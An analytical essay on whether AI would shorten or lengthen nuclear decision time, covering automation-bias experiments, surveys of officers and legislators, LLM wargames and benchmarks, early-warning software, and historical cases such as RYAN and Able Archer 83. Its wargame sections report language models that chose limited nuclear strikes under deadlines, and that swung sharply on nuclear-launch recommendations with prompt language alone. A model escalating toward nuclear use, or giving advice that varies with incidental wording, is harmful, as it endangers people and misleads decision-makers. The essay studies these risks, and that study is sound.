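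The experiment may understate how much officers would defer to such software. Its adviser was wrong about half the time, while a warning system might be right about every test launch for years. Lyell and Coiera, in a review cited by Kahn and colleagues, reported that people make more automation-bias errors with aids that are constantly accurate than with aids whose accuracy varies. The aircraft experiment also couldn't measure what happens when a machine fails to raise an alarm, because people could change their answers only after receiving advice.

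Professional experience seems to offer some protection against wrong advice outside the military as well. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), tutors and people recruited online answered questions about tutoring with an AI's help. When the AI gave only a wrong answer, the tutors were wrong 66 percent of the time and the others about 76 percent. Some would have been wrong anyway, but people who saw no suggestions did significantly better on the same questions. The tutors' advantage was no longer significant when the AI explained its reasoning without highlighting any text. An explanation on a president's screen might likewise make a wrong threat assessment more persuasive, even to an expert.

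All these people decided alone, whereas a missile warning goes to a conference of officers. If three people each had an 8.3 percent chance of following a wrong assessment and judged it independently, all three would follow it only about once in 1,750 cases. If the second and third accepted the first person's judgment, the chance that all three would follow it would still be 8.3 percent. Kahn and colleagues suggest experiments on teams, which could show where real groups fall between these extremes.

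### What officers and politicians say

Senior officers are closer than cadets to the people who would brief a president. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko 2026) surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023. The officers read descriptions of an imaginary large war in which the US Army used a new AI technology, and rated their trust in the technology. The descriptions randomly varied nine features, including the AI's purpose, its precision, how much control humans kept, and how many civilians died. This design, called a conjoint experiment, lets the researcher estimate how much each feature affects trust.

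On a scale from 0 to 1, officers' average trust was 0.70 for the most precise AI and 0.59 for the least precise. They explained that greater precision meant fewer false positives. They also trusted AI more when humans kept some control, and more for collecting intelligence (0.68) than for strikes. Of the purposes listed, collecting intelligence most resembles missile warning, so these officers might be fairly open to automated assessment.

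Lushenko presents the results as evidence about strategic decisions, but the scenario describes technology used on the battlefield. The survey measures what officers say about trust, and they never had to accept or reject advice. Officers were also told how precise the AI was, but nobody could say how precise software would be at judging a mass attack.

Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), in *Out of the Loop*, did use a nuclear scenario, but to study threats rather than machine advice. They asked two groups of British adults (800 and about 1,060 people), and then 117 members of Parliament, to imagine that Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030 and that President Putin was threatening to use a nuclear weapon if NATO responded with missiles or strike aircraft. In one version Putin keeps control of the launch, while in another an AI connected to Russia's early-warning systems will launch automatically.

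In the first group, automation added about 12 percentage points to people's estimate of the chance that Russia would carry out the threat. The members of Parliament put the chance at about 39 percent in both versions, although automation made them about nine percentage points less likely to support defying the threat. The experiments test whether an automated threat is credible and whether it works, but not whether people defer to machine advice, because nobody received any.

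The first group thought an accidental launch was about 13 points more likely with automation, while the members of Parliament saw no significant difference. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that politicians may have more faith in the testing a government would do before using such a system. A leader with that faith might ask fewer questions about a warning, though the survey did not examine this.

### Does time pressure make people defer more?

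If people rely on machines more when they are rushed, giving a leader extra minutes could reduce automation bias as well as allow more thought. Horowitz and Kahn treated the effect of time pressure as well established and did not test it separately. In their experiment, the time limit and how much of the aircraft was hidden both contributed to a round's difficulty.

Researchers disagree about how strong the evidence is that time pressure makes people rely more on AI. *Offloading Score* (2026), which proposes a way to measure this reliance, calls the evidence "robust". The study gave programmers either one hour or four to complete a task, and assumed that a valid measure should show more reliance under the one-hour limit. It cites an earlier paper by Rosbach and colleagues, who describe the findings in this field as mixed.

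The latest experiment by Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), shows why both descriptions are possible. Twenty-eight pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images. Two weeks later they judged the same images again with an AI's estimate beside them. They had a 10-second countdown for half the images in each round.

One kind of genetic test needs at least 25% tumour, so clinicians need to know whether the percentage is above or below that threshold. In 38 of 560 AI-assisted judgements, an expert who had been on the right side of the threshold moved to the wrong side, matching an incorrect AI estimate. Nineteen of these cases came with the countdown and 19 without, so time pressure did not make this mistake more common. A few experts might have changed their estimates after two weeks even without the AI.

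Time pressure did increase the weight that experts gave to the AI. Rosbach and colleagues measured this with a ratio:

Weight on advice = |F − I| / (|F − I| + |F − A|)

The weight given to AI advice measures how far an expert moved from an initial estimate toward the AI's estimate. A weight of 0 means that the expert ignored the AI, and 1 means that the expert adopted its answer. The average weight rose from 0.48 without a countdown to 0.54 with one.

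Suppose an officer thinks there is a 20 percent chance that an attack is real, and software puts it at 90 percent. If the officer gave the software's estimate a weight of 0.48, as without time pressure, the officer's own estimate would rise to about 54 percent. With a weight of 0.54, as under time pressure, it would rise to about 58 percent. Time pressure would therefore add only about four points to a shift of about 34, though those four points would matter if the officer was already close to reporting an attack.

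The AI also made the pathologists' estimates more accurate. Working alone, they were off by an average of 13.6 percentage points without the countdown and 15.3 with it. With the AI's help, they were off by 11.7 without the countdown and 12.2 with it, so rushed experts with the AI did better than unrushed experts without it. But the AI moved experts to the wrong side of the 25 percent line in 38 cases and to the right side in only 29. An aid can therefore improve estimates on average and still worsen yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to launch.

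Other experiments also give conflicting results. In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025) asked 129 people whether two photographs showed the same person. The photographs disappeared after 2, 5 or 10 seconds. People answered, saw the verdict of a simulated recognition system that was right 92 percent of the time, and answered again. The system improved their accuracy most when they had seen the faces for only 2 seconds. An earlier version of the experiment had found no significant effect, perhaps because people did too well on their own to need much help.

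Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey (2021), in *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, gave 45 novices either 5 or 10 seconds to find guns and knives in X-ray images. Their automated aid was right 85 percent of the time and, like a cautious warning system, made many more false alarms than misses. They found no evidence that people with less time relied on the aid more, though they note that several older studies found more reliance under extreme time pressure.

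The quality of the aid may explain part of the disagreement. People make more mistakes when rushed but the machine does not, so it makes sense to rely more on a machine that is clearly better than a rushed human, as the face-matching system was. The luggage aid was no better than people working alone, and overall it made their performance worse. Relying more on a machine under time pressure is therefore not always bias, but it becomes dangerous when the machine is less accurate than people think.

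People also defer more to machine advice when a task is harder, even without a tighter deadline. In *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, people classifying shapes asked for automated help more often on difficult problems and were more influenced by it. An ambiguous warning might therefore make officers defer more, however much time they had.

### Advice before or after a first opinion

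In the aircraft, pathology and face-matching experiments, people gave their own answer before they saw the machine's. Officers in an automated warning centre would probably see the software's assessment first, and might never form a separate opinion. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023) compared the two arrangements. Under time pressure, people who saw the AI's advice first were significantly faster than those who answered first. Among people who answered first, time pressure increased overreliance on the AI only marginally.

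Asking officers for a first opinion would therefore use some of the minutes the software saves. To avoid this delay, some officers could make an assessment without seeing the software's answer at the same time as others made one using it.

When the stakes are high, more time to think may not be enough to help people resist wrong advice from a machine. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), people who took longer over a decision were generally better at resisting wrong advice from an AI, although they also rejected right advice more often. People facing higher stakes took longer but tended to follow wrong advice more, though that tendency was not statistically significant. People also chose how long to take, so slower decisions may just reflect harder problems or more anxious people. Still, we shouldn't assume that a president would question a machine more with 13 minutes than with ten.

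### Seconds in the laboratory, minutes in a crisis

None of these experiments combines a leader, a nuclear warning and a time limit that the researchers varied. Schwartz and Horowitz surveyed politicians about a nuclear crisis, but gave them no machine advice and no deadline. Lushenko's officers had no decision to make. The cadets received advice under time pressure, but they were identifying single aircraft and earned a few bonus course points for taking part.

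The time limits were also very different from those a president would face. The tests with images allowed between 2 and 10 seconds, barely long enough to look at the evidence. The programmers had at least an hour. A president might have between 2 and 20 minutes, long enough to question an adviser but not to investigate the software. These results don't show whether people defer less to a machine when they have 13 minutes instead of 10.

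## What do wargames show about AI and deadlines in a nuclear crisis?

Experiments on machine advice usually test one judgement at a time, while a wargame puts players through a whole crisis. Since 2024 researchers have run many games with large language models, the type of AI behind chatbots. What we can learn from a game about decision time depends on the model's role. A model playing the leader makes the decision itself, so we can learn little from its choices about how much time a human leader would have. A model advising a leader could change how the leader uses that time, and software that classifies sensor data could change how much time there is. In most of the recent games, a model plays a leader, and very few of the games include sensor data.

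AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) argues that political leaders would never hand the decision to use nuclear weapons to a machine or follow its advice against their own judgement. That is a good reason not to treat wargames in which a model plays a president as forecasts. The argument is less reassuring about AI advice, because a president just woken by a warning may not have formed a judgement yet.

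### A last turn and a change of play

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. The models played 21 games, with 329 turns in all. In each turn, both players announced an intention and then chose an action without seeing the other's choice. The action did not have to match the announced intention. The 30 possible actions ran from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the opponent's cities. Each had a score that the models could not see, such as 175 for moving tactical nuclear weapons forward, 450 for a limited nuclear strike and 1,000 for all-out nuclear war.

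Nine games were open-ended, with a limit of 40 turns. The other 12 had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns, and whoever held more territory at the deadline won. The table leaves out three games in which a model played a copy of itself.

| Model | Open-ended games won and lost | Deadline games won and lost |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6–0 (100%) | 2–4 (33%) |
| GPT-5.2 | 0–4 (0%) | 6–2 (75%) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1–3 (25%) | 3–5 (38%) |

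GPT-5.2's play changed the most under a deadline. Its most severe action scored 175 in a typical open-ended game and 900 in a typical deadline game. A score of 900 lies between threatening the opponent's cities and preparing to strike them. The model reached the level of a limited nuclear strike in one of six open-ended games and all eight deadline games.

Claude's typical maximum was about 850 with or without a deadline. It lost more often under deadlines mainly because GPT-5.2 was more dangerous in those games. Claude won all three open-ended games against GPT-5.2 and lost all three with a deadline, while its record against Gemini went only from 3–0 to 2–1. In one 12-turn game, Claude was close to total victory on turn 11 and took GPT-5.2's earlier restraint as a sign of weakness. GPT-5.2 then threatened a strategic nuclear strike and won.

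The game also had a rule that could turn a nuclear-level action into a more severe one by accident. GPT-5.2 reached all-out nuclear war twice, both times because of this rule. Only Gemini chose all-out war deliberately, and it did so once.

AI Frontiers quotes a newspaper headline that called the models "more willing to start nuclear war than human counterparts", but Payne's games had no human players. The widely reported 95 percent figure is the share of games in which at least one side chose a limited nuclear strike or a higher-scoring action. Two of the higher-scoring actions were threats.

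### Was it the deadline?

With so few games, chance could explain some of the change. If deadlines made no difference, swings as large as Claude's and GPT-5.2's would each still occur about 6 percent of the time. The two swings are not independent evidence, because they come partly from the same games.

The deadline games also used different scenarios from the open-ended ones, which concerned alliances and shifts of power. In one deadline scenario, whoever struck first would probably survive and hesitation meant annihilation. In another, a government facing destruction had to consider "all options". Payne acknowledges that the design cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the scenario. The best evidence that the deadline itself mattered comes from a deadline game over mineral deposits, which did not threaten either country's survival. GPT-5.2's most severe actions there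 scored between 450 and 725, while it never went above 450 in an open-ended game.

The rules also rewarded escalation, because the player who chose the more severe action gained territory. A model that was behind near the end therefore had little hope of winning by holding back. Payne finds it alarming that no model chose any of the eight concessions on offer, but a model that conceded would usually have lost territory. League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, ran their own game between two nuclear-armed countries with AI players and concluded that the cause of AI escalation is still unknown.

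Payne's deadlines were also measured in turns, so a model had as much time to work out its answer on the last turn as on the first. The games therefore resemble the position of a leader who expects to lose for good by waiting, not one who has too few minutes to think. Open-ended games are closer to riding out an attack, and deadline games are closer to launching before impact. Faster assessment might give a leader 13 minutes instead of 10, but it would not remove the deadline. These games cannot show whether people would react as GPT-5.2 did, but if they did, removing the deadline would probably calm a crisis more than extending the deadline would.

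### Advice that changes with the question

Earlier studies had found that models tend to escalate. In 2024, Rivera and colleagues had models run eight countries through a simulated 14-day crisis. All five models escalated, sometimes suddenly, and in rare cases used nuclear weapons. That year, Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national-security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. The game had no nuclear options, but the models could be more aggressive than the experts, and the models' answers shifted when details of the scenario changed.

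*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), the largest recent test, puts AI models in the role of adviser. It uses 151 scenarios, 76 about crises and the rest about arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. In each crisis, eight models had to recommend one of five actions: no escalation, threatening conventional force, using conventional force, threatening nuclear force, or using nuclear force. The researchers varied which country the model was advising and asked every question five times, with the answer options in random order. They collected about 380,000 responses.

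No model recommended using nuclear weapons in more than 2 percent of its crisis answers. Recommendations to threaten nuclear use were much more common, at 8 to 22 percent depending on the model. Models recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31 percent of answers when they advised North Korea and 10 percent when they advised the United States. Some of that difference may reflect the countries' real policies.

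Inconsistent answers may be a bigger problem for a leader with little time. All five answers agreed for only 43 percent of the crisis questions. For 24 percent, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. A careful staff officer would have to ask each question several times, which takes seconds, and then interpret any disagreement, which could take minutes.

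Jensen and colleagues tested how models respond to pressure by adding sentences that described a threat to the country's survival and raised the possibility of a strategic nuclear strike. This increased nuclear recommendations by 4 to 8 percentage points for three models and had no significant effect on the other five. They did not test the effect of different deadlines. They also did not give the models the option of recommending that leaders seek more information, which might be the advice a president with an unconfirmed warning most needs.

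Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, found that the language of the prompt can change whether a model recommends a nuclear launch. Nine models advised a fictional country on the last move of a board game. The country had nuclear weapons, its opponent had none, and a launch guaranteed victory. Touchent asked each question 30 times in English, Japanese, French and Portuguese. When the country was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended a launch 40 percent of the time in English and never in Japanese. When the two sides were level, it did so 93 percent of the time in English and 17 percent in Japanese. Prompting in Japanese made little difference when the country could win only by launching. Five of the nine models recommended a launch in most cases whatever the language.

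In a follow-up test of the winning position, Touchent told Claude which language to reason in. With an English prompt and no such instruction, Claude had recommended a launch 40 percent of the time. With the same prompt, it recommended one 93 percent of the time when told to reason in English and 37 percent when told to reason in Japanese. The one-sentence instruction to reason in English more than doubled the rate without adding any facts about the crisis.

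GPT-5.2 took part in all three studies, with very different results.

| Test | GPT-5.2's task | How often it reached the level of nuclear use |
|---|---|---|
| Payne, open-ended | Lead a country for up to 40 turns | 1 of 6 games |
| Payne, deadline | Lead a country for up to 12 to 20 turns | 8 of 8 games |
| Jensen and colleagues | Recommend one of five actions in a crisis | Under 2% of answers |
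| Touchent | Advise on the last move, with no risk of retaliation | 93 to 100% of answers |

Part of the gap arises because each game offers many chances to use nuclear weapons. A model that chose them on 2 percent of turns would do so at least once in about 28 percent of 16-turn games. The rest probably comes from the rules and instructions. Touchent's prompt, for instance, included the national leaders' expectation that they would win but no mention of civilians or ethics. A good result in one test is therefore weak evidence about how the same model would behave in a command post, with different instructions and data.

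These differences also make it hard to say how much models have improved since 2024. Payne's models kept track of an opponent's reputation over many turns and had recognisable styles of play, while Rivera and colleagues found no reliable pattern in how their models escalated. Nuclear use was rare in the 2026 benchmark, but that was a multiple-choice test, while the 2024 study used a long game. Newer versions have replaced most of the models in all these studies.

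Users can reduce escalation with simple changes. Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, repeated part of the Rivera game with one small model, Mistral-7B. They ran it ten times for each change and scored how far each country escalated. Lowering the model's temperature, which controls how random its answers are, from 1 to 0.01 cut the average score by 48 percent. Asking the model to write down ways to de-escalate before it acted cut the score by 57 percent, and the model took no nuclear actions.

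Jensen and colleagues ran their models at a temperature of 1, and a lower setting would probably also make the advice more consistent. But consistent advice can still be dangerous. In their benchmark, Gemini gave the most consistent crisis advice and also recommended nuclear use most often. Elbaum and Panter scored only escalation, not whether the countries achieved their aims. An instruction to seek de-escalation might help a model advising on a border dispute, but it could also lead a model to explain away a real attack.

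### People with a machine adviser

War on the Rocks calls wargame data "fundamentally, human data" because players bring professional beliefs and attitudes to risk that may never come out in interviews. Games between AI models have no human players, so they don't provide this kind of data.

The tabletop exercise in *AI-NC3 Integration in an Adversarial Context* (Wehsener, Reddie and colleagues, 2023) is the closest match to a leader's staff using AI. Players advised the head of a fictional government in a crisis among four countries. They decided whether to adopt AI in nuclear command, then used it to merge data, support decisions and choose targets. In one round they had to consider attacks on the AI.

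The players trusted human sources more than the AI and discounted its output. Some pointed out that decision-makers know from training how far to doubt human intelligence reports, but don't know how far to doubt an algorithm. Yet the players were willing to keep the systems on during the crisis, partly to find out how accurate they were. In a warning centre, using a system while distrusting it would produce the trust gap Horowitz describes, and could take up time instead of saving it.

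One technical expert asked what the AI's output was for. Players could treat it as an idea to verify or as the verification itself. The technical players generally thought the first use was easier to defend, but it would save less time because somebody would still have to check the output.

The exercise did not measure how long players took or whether the AI improved their decisions. It also included AI researchers, who knew what to ask. Wehsener and colleagues think the results would probably have been very different with decision-makers who had little technical background. CSIS ran eight exercises on crisis monitoring technology with nearly 150 people, but *On the Radar* says they were meant to inform discussion and were not designed to produce replicable data.

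Schneider's best-known game tested the effect of a threat to the command system, and players had no machine advice. *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) reports on 580 players in 115 teams, each acting as the cabinet of a nuclear-armed country in a territorial dispute. Some teams learned that the enemy could probably use a cyberattack to cut off their ability to launch nuclear weapons. Others had the same cyberweapon to use against the enemy, and the remaining teams had either both the vulnerability and the weapon or neither.

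None of the teams that were vulnerable but lacked the cyber weapon used nuclear weapons, though they should have been the quickest to do so if fear for the command system makes leaders launch early. Many of their players said that doubts about whether their nuclear weapons would work made them more cautious. In the more intense of the two scenarios, 21 percent of the teams that had only the cyber weapon used nuclear weapons, as did 11 percent of those that had it and were also vulnerable. Schneider and colleagues attribute these teams' nuclear use to overconfidence.

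But many vulnerable teams gave up control in another way, by authorising lower commanders to launch or turning to automation, so that a cyberattack could not prevent retaliation. One team told its commanders to retaliate after a nuclear strike or a successful attack on the command system. Those commanders would have had to tell a cyberattack from an ordinary computer fault before firing. The game supports the concern that a government may change its launch procedures to protect its ability to retaliate, but it does not show that faster warning would cause such a change.

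CSIS ran another game with human players in early 2023. It used randomised crisis simulations for people with at least ten years' experience in national security, and varied what they knew about a rival's use of AI. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* reports that the rival's level of AI had no observable effect on the players' strategy. This is mildly reassuring about behaviour during a crisis, but the game did not test whether rivals would build missiles with shorter flight times over the following decade.

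### Warnings and real clocks

Wargames rarely test what happens when a sensor reports an attack. *Age of LLM* (2026) describes a strategy game between two models with an early-warning signal. Forty-six matches ended with a nuclear launch, and only the winner launched in each. The signal works only if a player can currently see an enemy missile silo. It never went off, so the losing models had no chance to launch on warning.

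*Maritime Crisis Stability War Game, 2021-2023* (Schneider) came closer to the question, using teams of three to five human players to test how the structure of an early-warning network affects nuclear stability. The archive entry describes the design but gives no results. A response plan in slides from the Hoover Institution (2023), which ran the game, called for putting nuclear forces on alert, giving launch authority to the commanders of individual platforms, and launching cyberattacks on the opponent's space systems, including those tied to early warning. One plan cannot show how often teams would do this, but it combines two of the moves most likely to leave the other side with less decision time or control.

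The best simulation of a short deadline is the Nuclear Biscuit, a virtual-reality experience in which the player, as president, has 15 minutes to decide whether to launch land-based missiles before an attack destroys them. Princeton University says that Sharon Weiner and Moritz Kütt ran it in late 2021 with students and with policy professionals in Washington. They concluded that the results cast doubt on whether a president facing an incoming strike would weigh the options as rationally as American policy assumes. *Nuclear Biscuit* (Weiner and Kütt, 2025) contains transcripts of the sessions and of interviews with the players. Because every player had the same 15 minutes, the simulation cannot show whether three more minutes would have improved anyone's decision.

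On 6 October 1977, a real president, Jimmy Carter, joined senior officials in a secret telephone conference about a simulated surprise nuclear attack. Documents published by the National Security Archive (2024) suggest that Carter may have authorised a retaliatory launch. The military designed the exercise to teach the president the procedures for using the nuclear war plan, so any authorisation is better evidence of the exercise's script than of what he would have done in a real attack.

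## Could earlier signs of an opponent's preparations replace minutes with hours or days?

The nuclear exercise that President Carter joined in 1977 simulated a surprise attack, which leaves a president only minutes to decide. If intelligence showed two days earlier that an opponent was getting ready, a president could do much of the thinking before any missile took off. Faster assessment in a warning centre, by comparison, might save three minutes. But signs of preparation, known as strategic warning, are much less conclusive than tactical warning, which is the detection of an attack under way. They show that an opponent may soon be able to attack, but the opponent may only be training or may not have decided yet.

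### What would software look for?

In July 2021, US Northern Command tested software that searched for changes in data already coming from satellites, radars, undersea sensors and other sources. According to The War Zone's *The Pentagon Is Experimenting With Using Artificial Intelligence* (2021), General Glen VanHerck, who led both Northern Command and NORAD, said users could set thresholds that trigger an alert, and someone could then point a satellite at the location for a closer look. He said this could give leaders "days" of warning, because in the past an analyst might not have looked at the relevant image in time. Engadget's *Pentagon believes its precognitive AI can predict events 'days in advance'* gives the example of a submarine preparing to leave port.

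The War Zone reports no figures for how often the alerts were wrong. The scenario also involved threats to supply routes such as the Panama Canal, according to Defense One's *AI Gives ‘Days of Advanced’ Warning in Recent NORTHCOM Networked Warfare Experiment* (2021). Success in that scenario would be weak evidence of how well the alerts would work for nuclear attacks, which are so rare that most alerts about them would be false.

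NATO is testing SINBAD, a service that uses daily images from the company Planet Labs. NATO Allied Command Transformation says the service can scan Russian and Ukrainian territory for changes at garrisons and other sites. Planet says the aim is to move from watching known targets to spotting unusual activity over wide areas, according to Via Satellite's *Planet Wins New NATO Intelligence Deal* (2025). The project was still a pilot in May 2026.

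Satellites can photograph a submarine leaving its pier or mobile launchers leaving their garages. Warheads are harder to follow, because a covered truck looks much the same whatever it carries. An intelligence agency has to intercept signals to detect changes in communications, and if it cannot break the codes, it may learn only that traffic has increased. Sensors cannot directly observe a leader's decision to attack.

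How early the signs appear depends on how much preparation the forces need. Some of the most detailed publicly available figures are for Soviet forces around 1980 and come from the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board's *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a secret US review declassified in 2015. The board read hundreds of documents and interviewed more than 75 American and British officials.

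| Soviet forces | Time to get ready, about 1980 | After changes in the early 1980s |
|---|---|---|
| Most silo-based ICBMs | Several minutes | Several minutes |
| Missile submarines on duty | 4 hours | 20 minutes |
| Missile submarines under repair | 8 days | 48 hours |
| Short-range missile brigades | A day or more | 8 hours |
| Long-range bombers | Many hours, perhaps days | No figure |

An attack with silo-based missiles alone might give no visible sign of preparation. Strategic warning depends on the attacker also wanting to use its slower forces or protect them from retaliation.

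The last column shows another weakness. The Soviet Union shortened these times because it feared a surprise attack, but this also left Western intelligence less time to notice Soviet preparations. Suppose a satellite photographs each site once every 24 hours, the sky is clear, and preparations begin at a random moment. If they take less than a day, the chance of catching them in a picture is:

P = preparation time / 24 hours

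The chance of seeing the preparations is one in three for a missile brigade that needs eight hours and about 1.4 percent for a submarine that needs 20 minutes. More satellites would raise both figures. *The emerging AI battlespace* (He, 2026) says that constellations now allow nearly constant observation. People could not examine so many images, which makes software more useful, but the paper also warns of threats to the AI that analyses them. An opponent could try to deceive this software too.

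### What could a leader do with several days?

VanHerck said early warning creates "decision space", in which a commander can move forces, send messages to the opponent and give the president more ways to deter an attack. In an interview with Breaking Defense, he argued that AI could help avoid a war as well as win one.

A few days' warning would also help with gathering the right people, the slowest and least certain part of the time budget. A president could meet advisers and allies, hear the main options, and make sure everyone could be reached at night. If missiles were then launched, the briefing could start almost at once.

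More importantly, early warning can make the final deadline matter less. Normally only 15 to 18 percent of Soviet missile submarines were on patrol or heading to their patrol areas, and no long-range bombers stood ready on runways. American simulations suggested that after riding out a surprise attack, the Soviet Union could deliver only about a quarter of the 6,100 warheads it needed for its wartime objectives. With several days' notice, it could have sent more submarines to sea and dispersed its bombers, which would have given its leaders less reason to launch their silo-based missiles before the first impact.

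These benefits fade if the warning lasts too long. Soviet naval officers reportedly thought the new readiness times were unrealistic, because they would strain maintenance and be hard to sustain. A country that dispersed its forces at the first sign of trouble might have to bring some of them home just as the danger peaked.

Commanders might also spend the extra days on something other than deliberation. Defense One reports that the 2021 experiment sometimes cut a commander's decision cycle from days to minutes. A commander who learns of a threat three days early but responds within ten minutes has used little of the extra time to think.

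### RYAN, a Soviet attempt to see an attack coming

In the early 1980s, the Soviet Union tried to detect preparations for a Western nuclear attack, partly with computers. The programme was called RYAN, from the Russian for "nuclear missile attack". In May 1981 Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, told a conference of his officers that the new American government was actively preparing for war.

In February 1983, KGB headquarters told its stations in NATO countries to look for signs that NATO was preparing to attack. It estimated that they would have seven to ten days to find them, between NATO's preliminary decision and the strike. It was especially worried about the Pershing II missile, whose short flight would leave little tactical warning. The advisory board thought Soviet leaders would usually have no more than ten minutes to decide after confirming an attack, so a week's notice would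 have been very valuable to them.

*The War Scare That Wasn't* (Miles, 2020) describes the signs that the KGB planned to watch for. They included unusually full car parks at government buildings, officials suddenly leaving dinners, large blood drives, museums evacuating their collections, farmers slaughtering livestock in large numbers, and banks moving assets to neutral countries. Most of these things also happen for harmless reasons.

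The reporting rules made false alarms more likely. Stations had to report every two weeks even if they had nothing new. None of the London officers working on RYAN believed an attack was imminent, but their station sent alarming reports anyway to satisfy Moscow. If headquarters had fed such reports into a computer, additional reports would only have made the threat look better documented. AI would have the same problem if the people supplying its data thought their superiors wanted bad news.

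According to the advisory board, RYAN's computer model combined 40,000 weighted elements to compare the military, economic and political power of the two countries, rather than to look for preparations. The KGB reportedly chose factors it thought had been decisive in the Second World War. About 200 employees entered new data, and the Politburo, the Soviet leadership's main decision-making body, received the results monthly.

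The model gave the United States a fixed score of 100. Its designers thought the Soviet Union would be safe at 60, preferred 70, and treated 40 as a critical threshold. By 1984 the Soviet score had reportedly fallen to 45. KGB analysts assumed that the United States might attack if it became strong enough, so a falling Soviet score was supposed to provide strategic warning.

But a country can become stronger for decades without planning an attack. The score measured what the KGB took to be a motive for attack, so a poor Soviet harvest could have pushed it across the threshold while every American submarine followed its usual schedule. A partly redacted passage in the review says that the Soviet Union would launch a pre-emptive attack within weeks of the score falling below 40. The board found no evidence that the Politburo had such a plan, or that the model was connected to military operations.

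Sources also disagree about how much of RYAN was working in 1983. The advisory board wrote that the model went into use in 1979 and became increasingly important to the KGB. Miles, who used East German, Czechoslovak and some Soviet files, found that it was a research project whose designers were still arguing about what to measure. About a month before Able Archer, the KGB's head of foreign intelligence told East German officials that the "central and fundamental decisions" had not yet been made. The final list of 292 indicators was not ready until 1986.

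These accounts may describe different parts of the programme, since the KGB could have had a working model of the balance of power before it had a reliable way to detect an attack. But the archives are much better evidence about the warning system than the board's secondhand reports, and they suggest that Soviet leaders had little reason to trust the system in November 1983.

### How dangerous was Able Archer?

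Able Archer 83, the NATO exercise that may have alarmed Soviet leaders, ran from 7 to 11 November 1983. It simulated a move from normal readiness to general alert and tested new procedures for releasing nuclear weapons. Some American aircraft taxied out of their hangars carrying realistic dummy warheads. Anyone watching for preparations for an attack would have seen several at once. Soviet planners expected a real attack to start under cover of a large training manoeuvre, as NATO's attacks always did in Warsaw Pact exercises.

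The advisory board described the Soviet response as unprecedented. Soviet forces flew more than 36 intelligence flights and moved some nuclear weapons to the units that would use them. They suspended other flights from 4 to 10 November, probably to keep as many aircraft as possible ready for combat. The board had "little doubt" that the exercise had genuinely worried the Soviet Union, but found it hard to judge how much. The National Security Archive concluded that the war scare was real.

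Miles argues that Soviet leaders never thought an attack was coming. Warsaw Pact intelligence knew the exercise's script in advance, and an East German spy at NATO headquarters reported no preparations for war. Soviet officers also monitored NATO's nuclear communications and believed they would recognise a real order to release weapons. The Politburo's next two meetings dealt mostly with domestic matters. Miles adds that the Soviet alert ended on 9 November, just as the exercise reached the use of nuclear weapons, when frightened leaders would have had the most reason to continue it.

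New evidence also supports the more worried view. American intelligence released in 2021 suggests that the commander of Soviet air forces in Poland ordered preparations for the immediate use of nuclear weapons. Kaplan (2021) concluded from these documents that the two sides had come closer to war than historians had known.

The evidence best supports a middle position. Some Soviet units did prepare for nuclear war, but no available archival record shows that Soviet leaders considered striking first. Many KGB files remain closed, and Andropov, by then the Soviet leader, was seriously ill and away from the Kremlin, so some discussions may have left no record. An accident or a more aggressive American response could still have been dangerous, whatever the Politburo believed.

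If Miles is right, Moscow stayed calm because it had sources that could tell an exercise from an attack. Software that only detected unusual activity would have raised the alarm without giving Soviet leaders any reason to dismiss it. Training it on earlier exercises might help, but an attacker could then disguise its preparations as another exercise. The Soviet Union had done this in 1968, using exercises as cover for sending troops into Czechoslovakia.

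The American side had the opposite problem. Leonard Perroots, an intelligence officer with US air forces in Europe, saw that Soviet forces had raised their alert level and advised against raising the American one. The advisory board thought the officers in charge had acted correctly but on instinct, because nobody had told them that Moscow might fear an attack. In 1984 American intelligence agencies twice told the president that Soviet leaders saw no real danger of imminent war.

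The board wanted analysts to give leaders several explanations, with the probability of each and the harm that could follow from wrongly rejecting it. Suppose analysts thought there was only a 10 percent chance that Soviet fears were genuine. Avoiding a provocative exercise would still make sense if wrongly ignoring those fears would do more than nine times as much harm as wrongly taking them seriously. Software that reported only the most likely explanation would not give leaders the information they need to make this comparison.

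### The warnings before Russia invaded Ukraine

Strategic warning worked unusually well before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. In early December 2021, American officials said Russia was planning for an offensive with as many as 175,000 troops. On 18 February 2022, President Biden said he was convinced that President Putin had decided to invade, and Russia attacked six days later.

The American government had nearly 12 weeks after the December warning to consult allies, prepare sanctions and threaten Moscow with them. It also released intelligence about Russian plans, which made it harder for Russia to invent a pretext. None of this stopped the invasion. A leader who receives early warning of a nuclear attack might use the time well and still have the same few minutes to decide when the attack comes.

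Commercial satellites photographed the Russian build-up for months, but the images could not establish its purpose. Russia said its troops were exercising, and leaders in Kyiv, Paris and Berlin doubted that a full invasion was coming. AI might have counted the vehicles faster, but the hard part, as in 1983, was judging intentions.

Preparations for a nuclear attack would probably be harder to see than those for Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Russia had to gather a large army near Ukraine, along with fuel, field hospitals and bridging equipment, whereas a nuclear strike could come from missiles that are already in position.

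### When a warning system can also find targets

A satellite that shows when mobile launchers leave their base may also help an attacker find them. Besides giving earlier warning, the Pentagon's 2021 experiment explored ways to put a rival's forces on land and in space at risk, according to The War Zone.

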